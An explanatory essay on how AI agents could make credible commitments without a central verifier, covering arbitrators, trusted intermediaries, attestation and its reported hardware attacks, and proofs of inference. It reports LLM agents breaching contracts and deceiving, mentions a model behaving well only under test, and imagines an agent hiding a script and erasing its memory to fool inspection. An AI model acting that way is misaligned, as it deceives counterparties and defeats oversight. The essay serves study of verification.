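# Credible commitments between AI agents without a central verifier

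## The commitment problem in bargaining and the idea of verifying through intermediaries

A commitment problem arises when two parties would both gain from a deal but do not make it, because one of them could profit by breaking its word afterwards and cannot show in advance that it will not. Economists and political scientists have studied the problem at least since the 1950s, mostly among firms, unions and states. It now also applies to AI agents (programs built on AI models that plan and act for a person or organisation), which have begun to negotiate and trade with one another. The familiar remedy is a central verifier, a single party that everyone trusts to check or enforce commitments, as courts do among people. Anni Leskelä describes such a verifier for AI systems in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk (a research group concerned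 with conflict between advanced AI systems). The essay also sketches an alternative in which agents could verify their agreements through other agents that they already trust.

### A trade that depends on a promise

Agent A can give agent C computing time now in exchange for C's promise to pay 13 next week. The time costs A 10 and is worth 16 to C. If C keeps its promise, each gains 3. If C breaks it, A loses 10 and C gains 16.

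Let p be A's estimate of the probability that C pays. A's expected gain is then 3p − 10(1 − p) = 13p − 10, which is at least zero when p is at least 10/13, or about 0.77. A risk-averse agent would require a higher probability. So even if C intends to keep its promise, A will reject the trade if it estimates p at, say, 0.7.

Haggling over the price goes only part of the way. At a price of P, A needs a probability of at least 10/P, so a price of 14 lowers the bar to 0.71, and a price of 16, which leaves C with nothing, lowers it to 0.625. Below that no price will do, and every increase gives C more to gain by not paying. Swapping the order makes matters worse. If C paid first, C would be risking 13 to gain 3, and would have to put A's reliability at 13/16, about 0.81. The trouble lies in the payoffs themselves:

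| | C pays | C does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A delivers** | A gains 3, C gains 3 | A loses 10, C gains 16 |
| **A withholds** | A gains 13, C loses 13 | no gain or loss |

A does better by withholding whatever C does, and C does better by not paying whatever A does. Yet both would prefer an honest trade to no trade. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had agents based on large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several simulated weeks, with changing prices, spoiled goods and lost deliveries. Nothing enforced the contract. The agents breached it against cooperative partners in 16 to 90% of episodes, and kept doing so when it became easier to satisfy. A can tolerate a breach rate of 3/13, or 23%, so A could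 rely on C's unenforced promise only if C resembled the more reliable agents. When the agents' prompts told them not to defect, or described institutional incentives against it, breaches fell to between 2.8 and 13.1% of episodes, well below A's limit. The comparison is rough, since breaching a catering contract can be less serious than paying nothing at all. The larger problem for A is that the same prompts significantly reduced the agents' earnings. C's owner therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out, and A cannot see whether they are there.

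An agent can also break a promise without acting in bad faith. *Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with promises that are defective from the start because the agent's deployment (the tools and memory its operators have given it) does not let it keep them. For example, an agent that keeps no memory between sessions could sincerely promise to pay next week but would not remember to do so. A therefore has to consider both whether C can pay and whether it will. If C is able to pay with probability 0.9 and, when able, is willing with probability 0.85, then the probability p that C pays is 0.765, just short of what A needs.

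### Credible commitment

C lacks a credible commitment, which is a promise or threat that the other side has good reason to expect its maker to carry out. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) is the classic treatment of the idea. In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Simply refusing to pay more would not convince the seller. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. The seller can now see that the buyer really won't pay more, so the buyer gains by giving up that option.

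Promises have the same structure. Schelling observed that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Without that right, nobody would lend the company money or sign a contract with it. C is like a company that nobody can sue, and it would be better off today if someone could force it to pay next week. In another example from the same essay, a kidnapper would like to release a prisoner who would gladly swear silence, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding.

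A and C can partly solve this problem by splitting the bargain into pieces. If A hands over the computing time in ten lots, each costing 1 and each followed by a payment of 1.3, then A never has more than 1 at stake, and C has a reason to pay for each lot in order to get the next. Schelling recommended this for parties who have no future dealings beyond the bargain itself. It works less well at the end of the series, when C has no further lot to lose, and it does not work at all for a computation that is worthless unless it runs to completion. Leskelä warns that in small deals generally, an agent that plans for the long term will be honest while the stakes are low, whatever it intends to do when they are high, so its record on small lots is weak evidence of how it will act on a large one.

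A and C may need more than better knowledge of each other. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, argues that there are essentially two reasons why rational states can end up in a war when both would have preferred a settlement. They may have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit themselves to the settlement. The second problem can arise even when neither side lacks information. Suppose two gunslingers each want most of all to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings don't solve the problem, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other may be killed the first time.

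The two obstacles call for different remedies, and either may affect the trade in computing time. If C would pay but A doubts it, better information about C is enough. If C would not pay, better information confirms A's refusal, and something has to change C's incentives or shift the loss from A to someone else. But better information can itself change C's incentives, because once others can see what C will do, C has to become an agent that pays if it wants computing time. This is roughly why Leskelä can treat the problem as one of transparency, and defines an agent's commitment ability as its ability to give others the same picture of its future behaviour that it has itself. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) warns that a lack of credible commitment may encourage deception and manipulation.

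A commitment device is any arrangement that makes a commitment credible. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) list escrow payments, legal contracts and assurance contracts, which are pledges that take effect only if enough others pledge too. For the near term, they expect more from smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that transfer money when set conditions hold, than from devices that rely on legal threats or social norms, because it is unclear how reliably LLM agents respond to such threats and norms. But a smart contract can act only on data it can read. It could pay A 13 on a given date, but to pay only if the computing time had arrived, it would need a trustworthy source of data on deliveries. A commitment device could also be built into the agent, for example by altering C's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) so that it always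 pays its debts, but C's owner could still switch it off before the payment fell due.

### Conditional commitment

C wants to promise payment on the condition that A delivers, and A wants to promise delivery on the condition that C pays. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that ordinary legal contracts work this way, since each party's commitment to honour the contract is conditional on the other's.

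The standard model for software is program equilibrium. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined players who each submit a program that chooses a move for them and can read the other's program as text. In a prisoner's dilemma, both can submit the same short program, which cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise, so both cooperate. If C changed its program to keep the money, the texts would no longer match, A's program would withhold the computing time, and C would get zero or less instead of 3. Neither gains by deviating, even though they meet only once. Tennenholtz proved more generally that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimise its payoff. The weakness, as Oesterheld (2018) describes it in *Robust program equilibrium*, is that the programs must match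 exactly. Two programs that behave alike but differ by a single character will defect against each other, which is why Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call these equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing texts. Reading programs also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in practice. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which LLM agents playing such games both cooperated and deceived.

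Tennenholtz's players also have a shared computer, which A and C lack. They submit their programs to it, and each player assumes that the text it reads is the program that will run. If A and C agreed on such a machine, it would already be a small central verifier. Whether an agent could instead inspect another directly, and how far that would establish which program will run, is a separate question, and a difficult one for systems as large and opaque as current models.

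### Commitments made before the bargaining starts

So far the price has been fixed at 13. If C paid, any price between 10 and 16 would leave both sides no worse off, and the choice of price divides a joint gain of 6. This gives each side a motive to commit early. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), Anthony DiGiovanni builds a model around this motive, using "bargaining" broadly to include lawsuits and diplomacy as well as prices.

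The model has two agents, Alice and Bob, and two phases separated by a time T. In the later phase, they report their demands to each other, along with what each will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, they split the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each takes its outside option, which may be to walk away or to fight. An agent's behavior in this phase depends on its program, a procedure that takes in information about the other agent's program and about the situation. This is a looser sense of "program" than Tennenholtz's. T is the first moment when both agents know which single program the other has committed to.

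Before T, each agent can credibly commit to constraints on its program, such as never accepting less than half. It can also open or close a channel through which it would learn of the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking further or developing new ways to commit. Committing early can help an agent because a constraint the other side knows about changes what is worth demanding. If A has bound itself to a price of at least 14 and C knows it, C must choose between a gain of 2 and no trade. But C may meanwhile have bound itself to pay no more than 12, in which case they lose the whole gain of 6 from trade. Conditional programs reduce this risk, since an agent can make its demand depend on what the other side has committed to. An agent may also commit to part of its program early and leave the rest until it has learned more, or close its channel for a while. If Alice closes hers, Bob cannot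 influence her by committing first, so he has less reason to lock in a high demand, though he may be closing his own channel for the same reason.

In the trade between A and C, an early commitment on price affects both how the gain is divided and how much A must trust C to pay. A needs to believe the chance of payment is at least 0.71 at a price of 14, and at least 0.83 at a price of 12. If C succeeds in forcing the price down, A may no longer trust C enough to trade.

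DiGiovanni's model, however, assumes that agents make only fully credible commitments, which is what A and C are trying to achieve. It also assumes that neither agent has private information and that only two interact at a time, so reputation plays no part. DiGiovanni grants that none of these assumptions is trivial, but argues that relaxing the first two would probably not change which measures against AI conflict look most promising. That may be right about conflict, but credibility is the whole difficulty in a trade that fails because A doubts C's word. The model's example of an information channel is a third-party server that both sides trust, but it does not explain where such a server would come from.

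### A central arbitrator

Leskelä's first collaborative proposal is to build an arbitrator for a multipolar world, in which several AI systems are powerful and none can dominate the rest. These systems may be too complicated for one another to understand, but a much more capable system might be able to understand them all. The arbitrator would examine an agent that wants to make a commitment and judge whether the agent really intends to keep it, but would not punish anyone. In the trade, it would study C and report whether C intends to pay.

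Leskelä prefers verification to punishment partly because agents with unusual goals might accept it more readily. They would only have to expect that being able to make voluntary credible commitments will do them more good than harm, without having to agree on any laws. If several agents of similar ability built the arbitrator together, each could be fairly confident that none of the others had secretly biased it. The arbitrator would probably have no goals beyond its task.

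The arbitrator has to be far more capable than the agents it checks, because those that most need checking are trying to hide something, and being somewhat cleverer than a mind is not enough to read it. Leskelä gives the example of the nematode worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped the connections between its 302 neurons, but after years of effort they still mostly don't understand how it works. The comparison is probably too pessimistic in one respect, since a wiring map leaves out much about how strongly the neurons act on each other, while an AI agent could hand over a complete copy of itself. Leskelä still expects that an arbitrator could not read honesty directly from an agent's internals. It would have to infer honesty in part from the agent's origins and history and from small inconsistencies in its behaviour, which a clever enough agent might cover up. Since the agents would go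 on improving themselves, the arbitrator would also need to keep growing to stay ahead, with resources collected from the agents that use it.

That makes it expensive. A and C gain 6 between them, so a check that costs more than 6 is not worth having, however accurate it is. Across a whole population, the arbitrator is worthwhile only if the deals it makes possible are worth more than its upkeep, and Leskelä is not sure they would be. But Leskelä suggests that if too few valuable deals remain to justify the expense, this may be because the important commitments are already in place. Agents would then have needed the arbitrator only for an unstable early period. That seems plausible for a few major settlements, such as a lasting division of resources, but less so for everyday trade, where agents keep making new promises to new partners.

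It is also an open question who would build it. Leskelä mentions AI laboratories and safety organisations, early AI systems acting together, and a single agent that some of the others find more credible than average and that sees an advantage in exploiting this. The last option is close to the second proposal.

### Verifying through agents already trusted

In the decentralised version, no agent needs to be far more capable than the others. Two agents may understand each other well because they share much of their internal design, a common origin or a long record of dealings, and an agent no more capable than the others may notice things about another agent that they miss. Leskelä's simplified example has three agents, and each pair either has trust or lacks it. A and B trust each other because they share many modules (components of their internal machinery), and B and C because they have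 a shared history. A cannot trust C, which is built very differently. Leskelä writes that if A and C want to deal with each other, it seems easy for them to verify their agreement through B.

B is then an intermediary, an agent that stands between two others that do not trust each other and is trusted by at least one of them. Each relation of direct trust is a link, and the links from A to B and from B to C form a chain. The scheme is attractive because the links already exist for reasons unrelated to the trade, so nobody has to pay for a giant arbitrator. How far it can extend depends on whether trust carries over from one link to the next. Leskelä supposes that it largely can, and the example assumes that it does.

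Leskelä calls this a rough sketch of the more sophisticated strategies that AI systems might devise, and says that even on generous assumptions "the bridge to plausible practical scenarios seems shaky". Leskelä's main reason is that the supply of links depends on features of the whole population that no single agent controls, such as how many agents share components or a past. A population of strangers with unrelated designs would have few links, although developers or the agents themselves might create some on purpose. Leskelä suggests that where links are scarce, agents could still sell one another evaluations of potential partners, and so assemble the necessary computing power without a central system.

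The sketch also doesn't specify what B does when A and C verify their agreement through it. B could do at least three things, and they leave A in quite different positions.

B could vouch for C by telling A that C will keep its word, without staking anything on the claim. B gives up almost nothing by doing this. Vouching helps if it raises A's estimate of p above 0.77, but A still loses the full 10 if B is wrong, and A has to consider why B would tell the truth.

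B could instead give a guarantee, a promise to compensate A if C does not pay. Suppose the compensation is g and A is certain that B would pay it. A then loses only 10 − g if C does not pay, and the probability of payment that A needs falls to (10 − g)/(13 − g). A guarantee of 5 lowers that probability from 0.77 to 0.625, and a guarantee of 10 lowers it to zero, so A can trade with C even if it knows nothing about C. B takes on the risk that the guarantee covers. If B knows C well and puts its reliability at 0.95, B expects to lose 0.5 on a guarantee of 10, which is small compared with the 6 that the trade creates. A now has to consider whether B can pay as much as whether B is honest. Schelling made the same point about a contractor with no assets to pay damages, whose promise is worth little even where courts will enforce it.

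B could also hold assets in escrow. C deposits the 13 with B before A does anything, and B passes the money to A once the computing time has arrived, or returns it to C if it has not. Payment then no longer depends on whether C still wants to pay next week. But C must have the 13 today, so an agent that needs the computing time to earn the money cannot use this arrangement. B must also be able to tell whether A delivered, which is the same difficulty that limits smart contracts. And both sides must trust B with the deposit. Schelling noticed the corresponding flaw in the house buyer's bet, where the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. C could likewise offer B a share of the 13 to hand back the rest. For a related contract, Schelling suggested using an institution that makes its living from such arrangements and depends on a reputation for never renegotiating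 them.

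## How one AI agent can check another

B could afford to guarantee C's payment because it knew C well and put C's reliability at 0.95. Unless B has grounds for such a figure, A has no more reason to trust B's word about C than C's own. The grounds might be a shared origin or shared modules, past dealings between B and C, an inspection of C's weights and internal workings, a signed report from the chip C runs on, or a cryptographic proof that a given model produced a given reply.

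"C is reliable" combines three claims that are easy to confuse: that a particular program is running, that this program will behave as promised (here, by paying 13 next week), and that nothing arranged earlier, outside the program, will undo the promise. Engineers have made by far the most progress on showing which program is running, but their results are easy to overinterpret.

### Shared origin and shared modules

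In Leskelä's scenario, A and B trust each other because they share many modules, so each can apply what it knows about its own dispositions to the other. People may do something similar. They share an evolutionary history and have strong adaptations for social life, and Leskelä suggests that this could make them better at credible honesty than AI systems trained separately and by very different methods.

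B first needs evidence that the resemblance is real, since an agent can claim to come from any developer. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) proposes an identity card for agents, a signed credential that ties an agent to its developer, code package, operator and the context in which the operator runs it. Each of the four has its own signature, so an attacker who takes over the operator's servers still cannot pass the agent off as another developer's work. The card is only a design so far. It would give B evidence of where an agent comes from, but how much B can infer from a common origin remains open.

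*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) converted several open language models to whole-number arithmetic and compared each copy with its original. The copy of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Copies of two newer models scored within two points of their originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. So a near-copy is a good guide to what the original can do, but is less reliable for predicting its exact words. Even a perfect copy can diverge, because ordinary floating-point results vary slightly with the software and with how the server groups requests, and one changed token can change everything after it. These differences hardly matter if C is strongly disposed to pay, but they do matter if C is close to indifferent, which is also when B most needs to know what C will do.

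Differences in instructions can affect behavior much more than differences in rounding. In the catering experiments of Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, changing the prompt alone made breaches much rarer. B could have the same weights as C and still be badly wrong about how C will behave if their owners had written different prompts. These results concern how similarly copies behave, not whether a model is better at detecting a copy's lies than a different model's. Similarity could even make lies harder to detect, since two similar agents may share blind spots.

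B can infer less about C from a shared module than from shared weights. Leskelä doubts that the parts of an effective agent's reasoning separate cleanly in a complex world, and points out that an agent could use a trustworthy module in underhanded ways. Even if B and C share a module for evaluating contracts, parts of C that B may never have seen determine whether a contract reaches C's copy of it.

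### A record of past dealings

B's own history with C is the most direct evidence of how C behaves. Suppose C has made n promises to B and kept them all. If C keeps each promise independently with probability p, the probability of this record is pⁿ. For p = 10/13, the lowest reliability at which A will trade, the probability of twelve kept promises in a row is about 0.04, so B can be fairly confident that C is more reliable than A's minimum. To be similarly confident that C's reliability is above 0.95, B needs 59 kept promises and no broken ones. Building that record takes a long time, and B bears the loss from any promise that C breaks along the way.

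The calculation also favors C, because it counts promises kept in small deals as evidence about large ones. Leskelä points out that rising stakes can even remove the reason to protect a record. In a contest for expansion, the largest decisions are those after which one side may no longer exist, so there are few future dealings left to lose. The stakes in ordinary trade are rarely that high, but an agent whose owner is about to retire it also has few future dealings to lose, and B may not know that the retirement is coming.

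A record is also tied to a name, and the program behind that name can change. C's owner could install new weights or rewrite the prompt overnight, and the 59 kept promises would then describe a different program. C could also deny breaking a promise. To prevent this, Zou and colleagues propose that the core of the operating system sign each of the agent's actions into a log in which every entry depends on the one before, so that later alterations can be detected. The log would give B a reliable account of C's actions but not of the reasons for them. Public reputation records make the same kind of evidence available to agents that have never dealt with C.

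### Inspecting weights and internal workings

B could instead ask for C's weights. With a complete copy, B could run C through simulated trades to see whether C pays, or study C's internals to find what determines whether it pays.

Trial runs are the easier of the two. But B chooses the test inputs, and real inputs will include messages, memories and prices that B did not think of. A model that can tell a test from a real trade may also behave well only in the test. Reading the model's internals would get around this if B could do it well enough. Leskelä divides the methods into those that build a model to be understandable from the start, for instance with fewer connections or separate modules, and those that analyse it after training. Building a model to be understandable constrains its design and may make it less capable. Even if B can interpret an agent's decisions, it may not be able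 to predict the next one, particularly if the agent is more capable than B or is trying to hide something.

Leskelä nonetheless thinks inspection could improve. If transparency brings more trade, agents have a reason to rebuild themselves so that others can read them. Early AI systems would then be poor at making commitments despite their other abilities, and their successors would be good at it. If that is right, inspection will be least useful in the early, unstable period when Leskelä expects agents to need commitments most.

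Inspection has drawbacks for C too. Its weights are valuable and easy to copy, and anyone who reads them might learn the highest price C would accept as well as whether it will pay. Cryptography can partly avoid these problems. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe a system that proves how well a hidden model does on inputs an auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion weights and an input of 512 tokens, the proof takes 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. B could test C this way without holding its weights, though it would see only scores.

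C's owner might also train a small agent for this one bargain and let B watch, which Leskelä discusses as a form of delegation. B need not watch the training itself, because the trainer can prove each step. Xia and colleagues report that, for light fine-tuning of models with 3 to 13 billion weights, each proof takes 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the training step. Proving a thousand steps would take 34 to 69 hours on one processor. B would then know how the agent was trained, but would still have to judge whether such training produces an agent that pays. Leskelä also suspects that carrying out the bargain would need a more general agent.

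### Attestation by secure hardware

C's owner normally controls the machine C runs on, so the owner could show B one program and run another. Attestation addresses this problem by providing a signed statement of which program is running on a machine. The statement usually comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data even from the machine's operator. A typical attestation goes as follows.

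1. Before the program starts, a security processor in the chip reads the program's initial memory and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. This fingerprint is the measurement.
2. B sends a random number that it has never used before. The chip writes a report containing this number, the measurement and the version of the chip's own firmware. The fresh number stops C from sending an old report.
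3. The chip signs the report with a private key that should never leave it.
4. B checks the signature with the chip's public key. That key comes with a certificate, signed by the chip's maker, stating that it belongs to a genuine chip. B checks the certificate against the maker's root key, which it already has.
5. B computes the measurement it would expect from the program C described and compares the two.

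If everything matches and nobody has broken the chip, B knows that a genuine chip loaded that program. But a language model's weights often load from disk after the start, and the measurement then covers them only if the loading program contains their fingerprint and loads only weights that match it. The same is true of C's prompt.

The method is fast, and AI companies have taken an interest in it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes servers that must prove themselves trustworthy before they can read encrypted user data. But B still relies on a central verifier, the chip's maker. Without the maker's certificate, the report is signed with an unknown key, and C's owner could produce one on a laptop. Every agent that accepts reports from that maker's chips depends on the same root key. If the maker misused the key, or a thief or government obtained it,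 the holder could certify fake chips and sign reports for programs that never ran. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, describes attestation as moving trust to the vendor's root keys, its firmware and its resistance to side channels, which are leaks through channels such as timing or memory traffic.

The maker has a much more limited role as a verifier than Leskelä's arbitrator. It does not judge anyone's intentions and need not be cleverer than the agents, so verification takes few resources. The market has several makers, and therefore several such verifiers. But if the links from A to B and from B to C both rely on one maker's chips, a single flaw can break both.

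Researchers have found several such flaws since 2025. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the protections of all three leading chipmakers. The attacker needs control of the machine's operating system and a cheap device placed between a memory module and its slot. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, and that Intel and AMD consider attacks requiring physical access outside the scope of their products' protections. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the weakness largely to memory encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and fixing this requires new hardware.

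The attacks continued in 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) covers one that feeds a chip its own old encrypted data. In principle, a host might be able to use this to restore parts of an agent's memory to their state before the agent made a promise. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, cites a software-only attack that extracts the seed of a chip's signing key. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) described two attacks on AMD's system, one of which lets a rogue host forge attestation reports.

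Much therefore depends on who physically controls the machine. *TEE Anchor* notes that a guarded data centre resists physical attacks better than other places. But if C's owner runs the data centre, the guards work for the party with the motive to cheat. If a cloud company runs it, B has to trust that company as well as the chipmaker.

B could also check the right machine and then talk to the wrong one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection. None stopped an attack in which the client verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. In the trade, B might verify an honest C and then accept a promise from an impostor.

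### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A proof of inference (the running of a trained model) removes the need to trust the chipmaker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the basic arrangement. The provider first commits to a model by publishing a short fingerprint of its weights. With each reply, it then supplies a proof that those weights produce that reply from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about them.

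B can check a huge computation without repeating it by using the sumcheck protocol, which lets a prover convince a checker of the value of a very long sum. The protocol suits language models because most of their work is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a sum. The sum's 2ⁿ terms are the values of f(x₁, …, xₙ), where each x is 0 or 1 and f is a polynomial over a large finite field (a number system with finitely many elements in which division still works). The prover claims that the total is S and sends a polynomial g in x₁ alone, which it computes by adding up f over all the other variables. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = S, picks a random field element r, and asks for the same kind of proof for the value g(r), which is a sum over one variable fewer. After n rounds, only a single value of f remains, which the checker verifies using the commitments.

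A prover that lied about S has to send a false g. If g has degree d, a false version agrees with the true one at no more than d points, so it passes a round with probability at most d divided by the size of the field. Solberg draws these random elements from a field of size about 2¹²⁴, which makes that probability negligible. For operations that are not sums, such as exponentials, the prover shows that every input-output pair it used is in a table of valid pairs.

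The computational burden falls on the prover, which has to account for every intermediate value in a kind of arithmetic that AI chips do not do well. Until recently, this burden was prohibitive. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. In November 2026 Anthropic, with partners including the Swiss university EPFL and MIT, released a prototype, FlashProve, which it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100, a data-centre processor, proves about 110 tokens per second. Proving 1,000 tokens from this model had previously taken 14.3 hours, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve still uses 70 to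 95 times the processor time of running the model normally. Solberg's system, Sable, takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference itself and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a less compute-intensive method. The provider commits to the whole computation but opens only the values along a path of neurons through the network, so each check covers a small part of the computation. The paper also includes measurements of zkLLM, a 2024 system that proves the whole inference.

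| System | Model | Prover's work | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds per inference | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve, from Pogorelec | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | about 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds |
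| Sable, from Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | about 44 tokens per second | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds |
| Path of neurons, from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama 2, 7 billion | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | 3.4 MB | 0.012 seconds |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the rows show orders of magnitude rather than a ranking. Whether a proof is worth its price depends on the deal. A 6.4-cent Sable proof is a small expense if A and C's joint gain of 6 is in dollars, but it would use up the whole gain if the 6 is in cents.

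B also has to check what a given proof covers. By default, FlashProve checks a single token, and a looser optional setting covers every token of a reply. Solberg points out that it would accept a reply that had been cut short, which could change what an agent appears to promise. "I will pay 13 unless the price of computing falls" becomes unconditional if it stops after "13". Sable checks the whole reply, including where it ends, but it is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that a hidden model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

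Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, which is why Solberg made the near-copies. C would have to run that version when it negotiates and accept the small differences in behaviour. Song's proposal keeps the original model and checks random samples of its computation. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass the check. Stricter settings need more samples and more computation. Ordinary bugs are also possible. Pogorelec notes that FlashProve exists as a paper, a formally verified protocol and running code, and that Anthropic does not promise that all three match.

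A sound proof that covers everything C wrote shows B which committed model made the promise, but not what that model tends to do. The proof is useful mainly because it lets B check that its other evidence about C still applies. Constantin mentions outside evaluators, who could confirm that the model they tested is the one a company serves. B could likewise confirm that the model that kept 59 promises is the one making the next promise. In Song's design, the commitment includes hidden prompts as well as weights, so C's owner could show, without disclosing C's instructions, that they haven't changed.

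### Why a verified program can still break its promise

C has promised to pay next week, and that decision will be a new computation on an input that does not exist yet. A proof of inference covers only a reply C has already given, and an attestation covers only a program a chip has already loaded. This does not matter for Tennenholtz's short programs, because a reader can work out what they will do with any input. Nobody can do this for a large language model, so B may know C's exact program and still have to estimate how it will act. C's owner could also decline to run the program. B would notice that no valid proof had arrived, but by then A would have delivered the computing time.

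A program can run exactly as written and still fail to do what its users want. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish trust that an output came from a given program and input from trust that the program reflects what people intended, or that its input is true. Secure hardware and proofs help establish the first kind of trust. Other tools can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. If C pays only when told that a delivery has arrived, a false notice that nothing arrived will make an honest C withhold the money.

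Leskelä's objection applies even to an agent that B understands completely. Suppose C rebuilds itself so that any inspector can read it. It would still take a lot of work to make sure that C had not secretly changed something in its environment beforehand. For example, on Monday C might set up a separate script that will empty its account on Friday, then delete its own memory of having done so. When B inspects C on Tuesday, the chip's report is genuine, the proofs check out, and C sincerely expects to pay because it doesn't remember the script.

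C even has full commitment ability by Leskelä's definition, since B and C now have the same picture of C's future behaviour, although that picture is wrong. Leskelä acknowledges a version of this problem, in which an agent knowingly leaves out processes that it started earlier and that are no longer part of it. A rule against hiding anything relevant would deal with such cases, but Leskelä thinks it is impossibly strict, because even tiny differences between two agents' beliefs can matter.

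B can ask what C's promise depends on, even though it cannot search the whole world for scripts. For a payment of 13, the list is fairly short: the balance of C's account, who else can draw on it, and which transfers are already scheduled. For a promise not to help A's rivals, the list includes everything C can reach and everything it has ever started. B may therefore be able to check C well enough to guarantee a payment without having good grounds to guarantee its conduct in general.

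## When trust passes from one agent to the next

B's check of C helps A only if A can adopt B's conclusion. Leskelä supposes that it usually can, because trust in a general sense "can be largely transitive", and expects this to keep the work of verifying commitments across a network manageable. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, argued the opposite about computer security. They object to any account of trust in which B can add to the things A trusts without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge.

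The two positions are compatible. Leskelä is thinking of probabilities, where B's word may give A some reason to rely on C. Christianson and Harbison reject a rule of logic by which A's trust in C would follow automatically. But A will trade only if it puts the probability of payment at 0.77 or more, and Leskelä's essay does not specify how much trust is lost at each link, or when no trust passes at all. Researchers in network security have worked on both questions since the 1990s.

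### Trust as a rule of inference

Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, defines trust as a rule that A follows. A trusts B about X when this holds:

> If A believes that B says X, then A believes X.

X is a statement such as "C will pay 13 next week", and the rule can cover some statements and not others. For software, Christianson suggests reading "believes" as "is authorised to act as if", which avoids the question of whether programs have beliefs. For example, A trusts B about C's payments if A's owner has authorised A to provide computing time when B reports that C will pay.

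Under this definition, A may trust B without thinking well of it, either because A has no better option or because an insurer will bear the loss if B is wrong. Christianson insists that trust involves risk, so A does not need it where A can check for itself. In one example, Bob issues a security certificate for some software after Carol has run the tests. Alice depends on Carol's work even if she has never heard of Carol. But the tests are public, so if Alice has the skill, she can repeat them and trust neither Bob nor Carol. Similarly, B can forward proofs of inference for A to check. A then needs to rely on trust only for what it cannot check, mainly B's experience of C and B's judgement of what C will do in future.

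Christianson then splits trust into competence and honesty. A trusts B's competence about X if A believes X whenever it believes that B believes X. A trusts B's honesty about X if A believes that B believes X whenever it believes that B says X. Together, these give the original rule. If C won't pay, B could still report that it will, either because B is honest but incompetent and believes the report, or because B is competent but dishonest and knows the report is false.

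### A proof that fails

Christianson uses these definitions to set out a seemingly easy proof that trust is transitive, in order to find the error in it. Suppose A trusts both B's competence and B's honesty about X, and believes that B trusts C about X. C now says X. A reasons as follows.

1. If B knew what A knows, B would believe that C says X.
2. B trusts C about X, so B would then believe X.
3. A trusts B's competence about X, so A should believe X too.

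A would therefore believe whatever C says about X, which is what it means to trust C. This argument is suspicious because it never relies on B being honest. It would work just as well if B were a liar, because A has worked out B's opinion without asking B. The error is in the first step. A knows what C said to A, but B might not take C to be saying the same thing.

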